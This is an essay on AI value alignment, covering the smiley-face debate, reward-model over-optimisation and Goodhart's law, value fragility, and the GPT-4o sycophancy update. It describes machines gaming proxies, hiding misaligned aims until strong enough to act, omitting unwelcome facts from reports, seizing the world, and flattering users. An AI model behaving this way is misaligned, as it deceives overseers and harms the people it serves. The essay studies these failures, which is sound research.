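Hibbard's example of his wife may count against him. If he valued only the sound of a happy voice, a good recording would do. He finds the idea of replacing her with one absurd because he also cares about her. A machine can use a model of the world to predict what usually causes smiles, but it will use that knowledge to get whatever its reinforcement rewards. Babies do come to care about their mothers, so simple values can grow into better ones. But babies have human brains, and Hibbard gave no reason to think that the same growth happens in any intelligent machine.

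The objection became famous through a chapter Yudkowsky drafted in 2006 for a book on global catastrophes. He quoted the 2001 design and asked whether a superintelligence with such a recogniser would fill the galaxy with molecule-sized pictures of smiling faces. The faces would be tiny because a machine maximising their number would make each one from as little matter as possible.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused him of preferring drama to reason, because the scenario needs a machine intelligent enough to take control of the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. Even the simple neural networks of the time, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical connections, could learn that distinction. Hibbard had also complained by email that the chapter attacked a design he had already replaced.

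### Telling pictures apart and classifying them

Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell the two apart. In an email of 12 June, Yudkowsky (2006) pointed out that this is the easy part, because a computer can compare two pictures dot by dot and find that they differ. Deciding which pictures belong together as examples of a smile is harder, and can't be done from the pictures alone.

A small case shows why. There are 16 possible pictures made of four dots, each either black or white. A concept sorts these pictures into examples and non-examples, so there are 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, possible concepts. If a teacher labels ten of the pictures, each of the other six could still go either way, so 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64, concepts fit the labels. In his later post *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky considers black-and-white pictures with 256 dots on each side. There are 2<sup>65,536</sup>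 of these, and the number of concepts is 2 raised to that number. However many photographs a teacher could realistically label, an enormous number of concepts would still fit.

A learner must therefore choose among the concepts that fit, using a built-in preference, often for simpler ones, that researchers call its inductive bias. This preference may not lead it to the concept the teacher had in mind. The table adapts Yudkowsky's example of two concepts that agree on every training picture.

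| Picture | Concept A: a person smiling | Concept B: anything that looks like a smile |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling people, in training | Yes | Yes |
| Frowning people, cats, boats and cars, in training | No | No |
| A new smiling person, after training | Yes | Yes |
| A galaxy or a tiny factory, after training | No | No |
| A molecule-sized smiley, after training | No | Yes |

A machine that has learned concept B can tell a smiley from a person, but the difference has no bearing on its reinforcement. Similarly, a stamp collector can tell a French stamp from a German one and still want both. Hibbard's charge of contradiction fails because the scenario does not require the machine to mistake smileys for people.

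Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a story about the US Army. Researchers wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each. It then classified all the remaining photographs correctly. But when the Pentagon tested the network on its own photographs, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

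Yudkowsky had met several versions of the story but had never found an original source, and he says it may or may not be true. It is better treated as a parable than as evidence that a real army project failed. The statistical point holds even if the story is false. The test photographs came from the same cloudy and sunny days as the training photographs, so a perfect score on them showed only that the network would do well on more pictures of that sort. Hibbard objected that he had never proposed to use a network like the army's. Yudkowsky answered that even a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake with the same photographs, because they did not contain the information it needed.

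People could in principle correct a machine that has learned the wrong concept, and Hibbard's later designs rely on this. Yudkowsky (2006), in an email of 6 June, argued that the correction would come too late. While the machine is too weak to make molecular smileys, nobody tells it that they don't count. Once it can make them in vast numbers, the frowns of a few programmers will hardly affect the total. He also rejected the idea that the machine would review its instructions and reject them if they seemed silly, because it runs on those instructions and has no separate, sensible observer inside it to judge them.

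Even a perfect concept of a human smile would not be enough, since a machine could fix real faces into permanent smiles. The recogniser may learn the wrong idea of a smile, or it may learn the right one and still measure something other than happiness.

The 2004 design deals with part of this problem. If people keep correcting the machine while it grows, they will catch many mistakes before those mistakes do much harm. Yudkowsky thought this made no relevant difference, because a machine designed to seek people's agreement with its definition could mass-produce things that resemble programmers agreeing. That is too dismissive of a system that people can still correct, but Hibbard's wording does allow this kind of failure. The agreement has to come from those the machine currently recognises as people, so if it starts to count mannequins as people, their apparent agreement will count too.

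By then Hibbard had abandoned the fixed recogniser, though he still held that long-term human happiness should be the basic value. In June 2006 he challenged his critics to find a disaster that the improved design would cause. Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, suggested that the machine would find the pleasure centres in people's brains and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006) answered that hardly anyone would recognise this as long-term satisfaction with life, and that the machine would recognise satisfaction by the same standards as people. He asked why it would do something people so clearly would not want. Powell said he would refuse to do it because he cared what people said they wanted, whereas Hibbard's machine would care only about making them happy. Hibbard replied that what people say is a large part of how they express their emotions.

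Hibbard's position, in its best form, is that if the machine has learned to value what people recognise as a good life, switching on their pleasure centres will not satisfy it. But this assumes that the machine's values will match its excellent understanding of people, which was the point in dispute.

### Loosemore's argument that the machine is incoherent

Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College in New York State, thought that all such scenarios were confused. The title of Loosemore (2014), *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, comes from an article by the psychologist Gary Marcus. Marcus imagined that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to reward. In another version, published by Yudkowsky's institute, a superintelligence rewires people so that they are happiest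 sitting quietly in jars.

Loosemore asks how a machine could be intelligent enough to be unstoppable yet believe that benevolence might involve forcing people into something they violently oppose. If a person seriously proposed the jars, most of us would doubt their sanity. Loosemore claims to find a contradiction in the machine's own thinking, so his argument does not depend on the machine sharing human values.

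Loosemore argues that any intelligent machine will know that its reasoning can go wrong. Its abstract concepts may not match anything definite in the world, its information may be out of date, its probabilities may contain errors, and limited resources force it to cut its calculations short. In the scenario, the programmers tell the machine that the dopamine plan conflicts with what they intended, and that a design error has produced the kind of bad conclusion it knows it is prone to. The plan goes ahead only if the machine answers that it doesn't care. Loosemore thinks that to give this answer, the machine must treat its conclusion as beyond question while knowing that it could be wrong. He calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", and expects a machine with such a flaw to notice it and redesign itself.

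Rob Bensinger named the standard reply in the title of his post *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, which he linked in a comment under Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories*. On this view, the machine understands the objection and fully agrees with it, but goes ahead because its builders never made its actions depend on such objections.

The reply works because a machine can be wrong about the world without being wrong about its goal. Suppose the goal is a certain level of dopamine in every human brain, and the machine plans to put everyone on a dopamine drip. If the programmers warn that the drip will kill half the patients, the machine should listen, because dead brains produce no dopamine. If they say that dopamine was never what they meant, the machine can believe them, and admit that it often makes mistakes, but the drip will still be the best way to raise dopamine. Loosemore's argument confuses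 the programmers' error in choosing the goal with an error by the machine in pursuing it.

The argument does work against a machine whose goal is to do what its programmers intended. Their protest is direct evidence that the plan fails by the machine's own standard, so ignoring it would be a mistake. The same holds for a machine that is unsure what its goal is and treats people's reactions as evidence about that goal, as in the model researchers call an assistance game.

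Loosemore would go further and add a separate part that compares each plan with what the programmers say they want. Yudkowsky had considered something like this in 2011, and warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains until they were satisfied. Loosemore finds that odd, because a machine that has to ask before it acts would have to ask the programmers before operating on them. He is right that a rule to ask first differs from a goal of satisfying the programmers, since only the goal gives the machine a reason to tamper with them. But a machine that obeys the rule may still choose how to word the question. The household machine could ask the father whether he would like to feel better in the evenings, get a sincere yes, and treat that as permission to drug his tea.

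### Machines with no written goal

Bensinger's reply is easiest to accept for a machine whose goal is written down in one place, separate from the knowledge it uses to pursue that goal. Loosemore thinks his opponents have only this design in mind. In such a machine, definite symbols stand for things in the world, a list of statements gives the goals, and a formula scores each possible outcome. Loosemore points out that nobody has made a machine of this type with anything like general human ability.

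Loosemore contrasts it with what he calls swarm relaxation, in which a huge number of small elements influence one another until they settle into a state that satisfies most of their constraints reasonably well. No single element represents "happiness", and no single line of code states the goal. Motives arise as thoughts do, from many weak influences at once, so context always affects them. Loosemore thinks human brains work roughly this way, which would make the seven billion or so people alive in 2014 working examples of the design.

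A machine of this kind has no fixed formula that overrules everything else it knows. Its understanding that people hate the drip helps determine what it does, so it is hard to say in what sense it would not care. Loosemore is right that such a machine would be much less likely to follow an instruction literally when the result would be disastrous.

His seven billion examples also include con men, who have no written goal and understand their victims' wishes very well, often better than the victims' friends do. They use that understanding to rob them. Plenty of people know that someone objects to what they are doing and do it anyway, without any contradiction in their thinking. So a mind can know what others want and not care, even if nobody has written its goals down. But without an explicit goal, the reply loses its predictive power. If a machine has the explicit goal of raising dopamine,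 one can work out that it will tend to favour the drip. To predict what a swarm would do, one would have to know how much weight people's objections carry against everything else, which can't be worked out from the design alone.

Bensinger also granted that a superintelligence too dim to understand human values makes little sense. But he argued that a much weaker machine might be able to design better machines before it understood those values, and could pass on a bad goal. Another commenter objected that this assumes builders who keep the goal separate from everything else the machine learns. If the machine's moral sense can develop along with its other abilities, each generation should reason about morality better than the last. That seems right about reasoning, but it still leaves open the earlier question of whether the machines would act on it. A design that lets the goal develop could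 also let it develop badly.

### What language models change

None of these writers could test how a machine would interpret human values, because no machine at the time understood much. Language models have made such tests possible. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. Developers then train it further to give answers that people approve of. If someone asks such a model whether a galaxy full of molecular smileys would be a happy place, it will answer no and explain why quite well.

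In a 2023 LessWrong post, Matthew Barnett argued that specifying human values to a machine had turned out to be easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected. His evidence was that GPT-4 could already judge everyday outcomes about as sensibly as most people, and that anybody could consult its judgement. He did not claim that Yudkowsky's group had expected machines never to understand human values, or that GPT-4 cared about those values. Yudkowsky replied that his concern had always been getting values into what a machine wants, which is different from getting them into what it knows.

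The old texts partly support both sides. In 2006 Yudkowsky accepted that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a smile, so the success of language models does not refute his objection at the time. But in *Magical Categories* he called the central problem one of communication, and said that no training data could fully specify a category like "good". Language models have learned much more about that category from human writing than his example of three labelled smiles would suggest. If the difficulty was communicating the idea at all, it is now much smaller.

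Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel goes well beyond Barnett. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he agrees with Yudkowsky that nobody could write human values down. Someone buying a household product weighs its price, safety, looks, reliability and much else, but cannot say exactly how much each one matters and is unaware of some of the things that influence the choice. But language models pick up these unstated values from human writing. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these models.

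Another of his reasons is that a machine that tried to work out every consequence of every possible action would never finish, so a practical intelligence needs values to decide what is worth considering. He also thinks that language models have no drives of their own, because they never had to keep themselves alive, and that they take their goals from the people who use them. In his view, the remaining task is to make sure they intelligently apply the ethics they have learned.

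Heylighen is persuasive about what the models have absorbed, but less so about orthogonality. A sense of what matters to people is useful for many purposes, including fraud. If a language model takes its goals from its user, the same model can help a nurse or a swindler equally well, which seems to illustrate the orthogonality thesis more than contradict it. Developers do train models to refuse swindlers, but that refusal comes from the developers' training and not simply from what the model has read. Heylighen himself accepts that reward hacking is a real problem. This happens when a system finds a loophole that earns it the reward without doing what the designers wanted.

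Yudkowsky has not moderated his conclusion. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that developers grow modern AI systems through training and cannot choose the goals those systems end up with. On that view, a model's fluent account of human values is little evidence of how a more powerful successor would act.

The two sides often answer different questions: whether a machine knows what people value, whether the target its developers train it towards reflects that knowledge, and whether the training makes the machine aim at that target. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the others.

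Hibbard's side has largely won the argument about knowledge. A warning that depends on a superintelligence mistaking a smiley for a happy person is out of date. Some gaps will remain, because new technology creates cases that people have not made up their minds about. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was bitterly disputed. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not have taught a machine whether switching off her life support would be murder, because the question had never come up. Today's models were trained on the arguments about life support, but not on those that people will have in future about copied minds or redesigned emotions.

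Whether the training target expresses this knowledge depends on the developers. Hibbard's 2001 recogniser expressed very little of it because it looked only at faces, voices and gestures. Developers could now do far better by asking a language model to judge each outcome and rewarding the machine when the judge approves, which is the practical side of Barnett's point. Suppose the household machine is rewarded when such a judge reads an account of the father's day and finds that he was happy. The judge would not accept a polite rating of nine if the account also described him crying. But if the machine writes the account, it may leave out the crying. A manufacturer might also prefer to reward the machine for renewed subscriptions, even though the judge's approval would be a better target. What happens when a powerful optimiser searches for anything the judge will approve is a separate question.

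Even if the machine is rewarded only when the father is truly happy, training might give it a different aim that earns the same reward. Making him happy and getting the judge's approval may have required the same actions in every training case, just as tanks always appeared with clouds in the tank problem. The machine could then have ended up with either aim, even if it understood the difference between them.

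Good behaviour during training would not show which aim the machine had. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post noticed that this problem gets worse as the machine's understanding improves. A machine that wanted smiles of any kind, and understood its situation, would gain far more from being trusted until it was strong than from the few smiles it could win while weak. It would therefore avoid doing anything disturbing, and might tell its programmers that it understood what they meant by happiness. A machine that did understand, and cared, would tell them the same thing. The programmers would learn more from situations where helping a person and winning approval require different actions, provided that the machine did not realise it was being tested.

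## What happens when an almost correct goal is pursued very hard

Suppose the training works, and the household machine aims at exactly the target its developers chose. If that target is almost right, a weak machine will usually produce an almost right result, but over-optimisation by a powerful machine can leave the father worse off than if the machine had done nothing. Many writers call this problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. How bad it gets depends largely on what kind of mistake the target contains.

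### Ten hours of the father's day

The machine arranges ten hours of the father's day. It can fill each hour with something that lifts his measured mood, such as music or a favourite film, or leave the hour for him to use as he likes. Let m be the number of hours spent on mood and a (for autonomy) the number he runs himself. Suppose the day is worth √m + √a to him, so each extra hour of either kind adds less than the one before. The machine can measure only his mood, so its score is √m.

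| Hours for mood (m) | Hours he runs himself (a) | Machine's score (√m) | True value (√m + √a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Between two and five hours, the score and the true value rise together. If the daughter checked on the machine during this period, she would see her father's life improving and have good reason to let it continue. After five hours the true value falls while the score keeps climbing, so a machine too weak to get past that point would have served him well. The last hour does the most damage, taking 0.84 from the true value while adding 0.16 to the score.

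### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a model in which a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the attributes compete for limited resources. A robot receives a goal that covers only some of these attributes, and it keeps changing the world to score higher on that goal for as long as it can. If this process settles, every attribute missing from the goal ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could still lower a missing attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one in its goal, so the process would not have settled.

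Driving an attribute to its minimum isn't always disastrous. The father can't have fewer than zero hours to himself, and even at zero his day is worth 3.16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a further theorem about when the loss has no limit. They assume that pushing the world far enough in any direction eventually makes it either impossible or bad, which tends to hold when people care less about each extra unit of a good thing. Then, however low a value we choose, the robot will end up with a world worth less than that if some omitted attribute can fall low enough. This holds for any optimisation method and any incomplete set of attributes the designers include.

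In their example, a website ranks posts. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety of posts and community wellbeing, but they include only two of these in the goal. Whichever two they choose, overall value may rise at first but eventually falls below where it started.

The theorems cover only goals that give the omitted attribute no weight at all. Suppose instead that the household machine had a poor sensor for autonomy and gave it half the weight it deserves, maximising √m + ½√a. It would stop at eight hours for mood and two for autonomy, for a true value of 4.24, which is no worse than at the start and about 95 per cent of the best possible. With a tenth of the proper weight, the machine would leave the father only six minutes to himself, and the true value would be 3.46, or 77 per cent of the best. So a goal can misweight something quite badly and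 still produce tolerably good results, provided that it includes the thing.

### Measuring with error

A proxy may also cover everything that matters but measure it inaccurately. Suppose the machine compares many plans for the father's week, and each plan's score is its true value plus an error. If value and error are independent, and both follow a bell curve with mean zero and the same spread, a plan that scores 4 has an expected value of 2, because value and error each account for half the score on average. With unequal spreads, the expected value is the score multiplied by Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)), where V is the value, X is the error and Var is the variance, a measure of spread. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and conclude that, under these assumptions, a higher score always means a higher expected value. The father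 still gains from a harder search, though on average he gets less than the machine predicted.

Extreme errors are very rare when errors follow a bell curve. Some quantities, such as financial returns, take extreme values much more often, and statisticians call their distributions heavy-tailed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the errors in a machine's scores are heavy-tailed and the plans' true values are not, then as the machine requires higher scores, the expected value of a plan that qualifies can fall back to that of an average plan.

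As a crude example, suppose the true values of plans follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The machine scores plans correctly, except that a software fault gives one plan in a million a score of 1,000 regardless of its value. Among a million plans, about 1,350 have a true value above 3, so a machine that picks any plan scoring above 3 will nearly always get a good one. But only about one plan in a billion has a true value above 6, and a billion plans include about a thousand with faulty scores, so nearly every plan scoring above 6 is an ordinary one that was scored wrongly.

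When developers train a language model on a reward, they try to contain errors in that reward by penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which compares how likely each answer was before and after the training. Kwa and colleagues show that heavy-tailed errors can defeat this penalty. If a model gives an absurd answer once in a million attempts and wrongly receives ten million points for it, its average score rises by ten while its behaviour hardly changes. They also examined two publicly available scoring models and found mostly light tails, meaning that extreme scores were rare. This is reassuring about those two models, although nobody could check all of the more than 10<sup>2000</sup> texts that they might have to score.

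Light tails are enough only if the errors are independent of the value. In a counterexample from the same paper, the machine scores very good and very bad plans correctly and misjudges middling ones. Its errors follow a bell curve and average zero at every level of value, but they spread twice as widely as the values do. A very high score is therefore more likely to come from an overrated middling plan than from an excellent plan scored correctly, so a machine that selected for ever higher scores would end up with a mediocre plan.

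### Curves from reward models

Nobody can plot the true value of the father's day, but researchers can build a small version of the problem in which they know the right answer. They use reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use a reward model's scores as the reward when they train a chatbot. Measuring over-optimisation with real people would require an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score, the gold score, as the truth. They had the large model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained much smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies.

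They then optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores gradually change the language model itself. With both methods, the proxy's score went on rising while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. These formulas fit the gold score R:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
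- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from where they started. The constant α determines the early gains, and β determines how quickly they turn into losses. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, it returns to that level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

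Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had seen results only for n up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they were more robust to optimisation. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. In their reinforcement-learning runs, a penalty on KL divergence worked no better than stopping early.

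Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. This would also explain why the gold score fell even though the reward models Kwa and colleagues tested had light tails. An answer that the proxy greatly overrates because it is far too long is also a worse answer, so the proxy's error and the answer's value are not independent.

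Later work has found the same problem in other settings. Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. Correcting for the known bias towards length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), also reports over-optimisation in reinforcement learning, direct training on preferences and selection among finished answers.

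Sometimes optimizing a proxy doesn't improve the true reward even at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) studied models trained on legal reasoning with a proxy that rewarded surface features of their answers. The proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed around zero throughout, so anyone watching only the proxy would have thought the training was very successful.

More data should help, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured how much. The study used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, it recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach before over-optimisation set in. This peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going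 from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40 per cent. The plain logarithm fits some of the results nearly as well or slightly better, but even then the gain would only double. The paper's theory also implies that the safe amount of optimisation grows only with the logarithm of the data, which is discouraging if a superintelligence can search millions of times harder than today's systems.

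These experiments leave out some of what could go wrong in the father's case. The gold model's preferences are the truth by definition, whereas people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, much as he taps nine out of politeness. Gao and colleagues also note that their language models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They expect stronger systems may do so, and warn that their curves might then no longer hold.

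### Value fragility

In his 2009 post *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in detail. He wrote that human value has many dimensions, and losing just one of the important ones could leave nothing of worth. If people lost their capacity for boredom, they might spend eternity replaying one perfect experience. If they stopped caring about contact with reality, they might spend it inside machines that feed them pleasant illusions. A civilisation that lost consciousness might go on inventing and building with nobody to enjoy the results.

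This goes further than the example of the ten hours, where the father lost 29 per cent of the best possible value when he lost all his autonomy. If his day had been worth √m × √a, he would have lost all of it, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. Yudkowsky's examples are like this second case, because the lack of one ingredient spoils the rest.

In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for an argument that would cover slightly wrong values in general. The best he has found is that two sets of values can agree closely about the options people ordinarily face, but that this agreement breaks down somewhere in the far larger range an extreme optimiser searches. Once it has broken down completely, an option's being the best by the wrong values is no evidence of its worth by the right ones. We should expect it to be about as good as an option picked at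 random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth nothing to anybody. Carlsmith cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco area that share a track for many stops and then run to opposite ends of the map.

Carlsmith points out that this argument still needs to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. The theorems on error partly explain this. With heavy-tailed errors, the expected value of the winning option falls back to the average of all the options, as the argument requires. An average result may be tolerable when the options are plans for the father's week, but not when they are arrangements of matter. With light-tailed and independent errors, the expected value keeps rising. Value fragility therefore holds for only some kinds of error, and nobody has shown which kind a superintelligence's values would contain.

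Carlsmith distinguishes value fragility from the claim that people who start with slightly different values would still disagree after long reflection. Reflection might bring nearly everyone to the same values, even if any other set of values would lead somewhere worthless. Or people might never quite agree, yet live happily in one another's ideal worlds. But if values are fragile and reflection does not bring people together, most people's ideal futures would be nearly worthless to one another. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a blissful life inside an experience machine, so by Yudkowsky's standard they would ruin the future about as thoroughly as a paperclip maximiser. Carlsmith doesn't believe things are that bad, and thinks a great many people would create a far better future than a paperclip maximiser would. If he is right, at least some differences in values would not ruin the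 future, even under hard optimisation.

He also separates what a machine would do with the world from whether it would try to seize it. A superintelligence that could take over without risk might do so to raise the future from 99 to 100 per cent of what it wanted, so this danger does not require fragile values. Fragility matters more if taking over would be difficult. A machine would then have a strong reason to try only if it expected little from a world that humans ran. If values are fragile, it would expect very little, just as people would from a world the machine ran.

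### Grace's faces

Carlsmith also mentions an objection from Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts. Yudkowsky's examples are rather special kinds of small difference, since each removes a whole ingredient. In a 2022 essay of counterarguments to the case for AI catastrophe, Grace compares human values with human faces. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a face, hardly any possible pictures are faces, and a face without a nose is badly wrong. Yet image generators learned from photographs to draw faces that look real. Their concept of a face probably differs from ours in small ways, but it is close enough to use. Perhaps a machine could learn human values equally well.

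The results on omitted attributes give her some support, because they apply to goals that ignore something completely, and a machine that learns from a vast number of examples will probably give some weight to most of what people care about. Giving autonomy half its proper weight still kept the father's day at 95 per cent of its best. The reward-model experiments also show that larger models trained on more data are better proxies, as one would expect if learned concepts gradually approach the right one.

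But an image generator draws pictures similar to the ones it has seen rather than searching for the most face-like picture possible, so it stays close to the region where its concept is accurate. When researchers search instead for the picture that a recogniser scores highest, they often get a strange pattern that no person would take for the object, which is a milder version of the galaxy full of tiny smiles. The gold score also held up under light optimisation and fell under heavy optimisation, although the proxy was the same throughout. Grace's example is good evidence that a learned concept can stay accurate in ordinary use, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a machine maximises it.

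A machine could perhaps use what it has learned about good days the way an image generator uses what it has learned about faces. It would produce a day much like the good days people have lived and described, rather than search for the highest-scoring day possible.

### Optimising less hard

Researchers have looked for ways to build in this kind of restraint. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy study a machine that pursues a goal about outcomes and has an enormous number of outcomes to choose from. Its pursuit of the goal very probably ends in catastrophe, and one remedy they discuss is limiting the machine's power to optimise.

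A simple limit is to let the machine accept any plan that scores above some threshold. A low threshold leaves most of the choice to chance, while a very high one brings back the original problem, because the theorem about heavy-tailed errors applies to this kind of machine. A modest goal also does not guarantee modest behaviour, as in Bostrom's example of a machine that makes 32 paperclips and then checks them forever.

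In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, proposed a more careful design called a quantilizer. It starts from a range of plans that people consider reasonably safe, such as those a good human carer might think of, and picks one at random from the top 1 per cent by score. If one in a million of the carer's plans would be disastrous, the machine will pick a disastrous one at most one time in 10,000. In the example with faulty scores, only one in 10,000 of the top 1 per cent of plans has a faulty score, and the top 1 per cent are worth about 2.7 on average. A machine that searched many millions of plans for the highest score would choose one with a faulty score, worth nothing on average.

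Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a machine that has to leave everything outside its goal as it found it, so that any rise in its score is a real gain. But all ten of the father's hours are in use, so this machine could not add an hour of music without taking an hour from something else, and it would have to do nothing. Their other proposal, which achieves more, is to let a person revise the goal at regular intervals. The daughter would tell the machine to work on mood as long as another hour spent on it adds more than an hour of autonomy would, and would stop it at five hours of each. This works only if the machine wastes nothing, moves slowly enough for her to react and leaves her free to change the goal.

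She also has to recognize the five-hour point when she reaches it, which is a serious difficulty for any plan that relies on stopping in time. Gao and colleagues could see the gold score start to fall, but the daughter sees a mood score that rises from two hours all the way to ten. So she needs other evidence of how her father is doing, such as a long talk with him.

Restraint limits how much happiness a superintelligent machine could bring. If no human carer can think of a plan that cures the father's nerve pain, a machine limited to the best of the carers' plans won't cure it either. Its builders might let it search hard for a drug, since doctors can test drugs, but only mildly for ways to arrange his life. This seems sensible, but drug trials rely on proxies too, and a drug might reduce the pain he reports by making him care less about everything.

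It is also unclear whether a superintelligence would hold back. Many writers on AI risk assume that a very powerful mind would optimise to the extreme for whatever it wants. Carlsmith questions this because it presupposes that the machine has a single formula to maximise, cares only about outcomes, cares about them arbitrarily far into the future, and always values twice the resources twice as much. A machine could instead care about how it treats people as well as about results. It might also get 99 per cent of what it wants from a small part of the world, and then have little reason to fight anyone for the rest.

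Carlsmith has not found a strong argument for some people's hope that competition among many powerful agents would prevent extreme outcomes even if no single agent held back. A dozen machines might divide the universe and each fill its share with a different worthless object, which would be no better for people than a universe full of paperclips.

He also wonders why anybody would want a less optimised future, since "less optimised" sounds like "worse". It would be worse if the machine maximised √m + √a, but the household machine maximises only √m, so the father is better off if it stops halfway. The case for restraint is therefore only as strong as the doubt about the goal, and the amount of restraint needed depends on how wrong the goal is. Even a mild pursuit of paperclips would produce very little that people value. A machine with a slightly mistaken idea of being helpful and honest might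 behave well through a great deal of optimisation before the mistake mattered, but nobody yet knows how much.

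## Evidence from AI systems trained on human approval

Chatbots offer some evidence of what happens when a machine's goal is slightly wrong, because developers already train them partly on signs that people are pleased, such as a paid rater's choice between two answers or a user's click on a thumbs-up button. Nobody could rate every answer, so developers often use a reward model to estimate the ratings, and training makes the answers it scores highly more likely. Developers usually combine this score with other signals, such as whether an answer is correct.

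A thumbs-up shows that a person approved of an answer when he read it, but not whether the answer did him any good later, or whether he would endorse it once he knew the facts and had thought them over. Suppose a father asks a household machine whether he was right to shout at his son, and it tells him he was. He may give the answer a thumbs-up that evening and be lonelier a month later because he never apologised. Or the machine's company may make him less lonely, and he may still wish, looking back, that it had told him the truth.

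### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used through ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began to bring back the previous version on Monday.

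According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may have made the flattery worse in some cases.

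Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It trusted the users' approval over the testers' unease, which it later called the wrong decision.

The episode is good evidence that approval can mislead a company even when it has other information. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the thumbs signal contributed. The company changed several things at once, published no figures and described its explanation as an early assessment. User feedback also helped expose the problem, since it was among the signals OpenAI watched in the days after the release. Written complaints about a chatbot's manner give the company more information than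 thumbs ratings do.

OpenAI's tests with users measured approval in the moment, not wellbeing or reflective endorsement. In a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with flattery that people tire of. Long-term satisfaction is a better proxy for wellbeing than immediate approval, but it is still imperfect, because a person can be satisfied for years with a machine that always takes their side.

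### What flattering advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common flattery was in language models, then ran experiments to test how it affects the people who receive it. They gave 11 models 11,587 prompts about personal matters. When people asked for general advice, the models endorsed what they had done or planned to do 48 per cent more often than human advisers did. Another 2,000 prompts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these writers had, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases on average.

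The three experiments had 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, each person imagined being in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or said they were in the wrong. In the third, people described a real conflict of their own to a chatbot, which took either their side or the other person's over eight rounds of conversation. The table compares people who got flattering replies with those who got disapproving ones.

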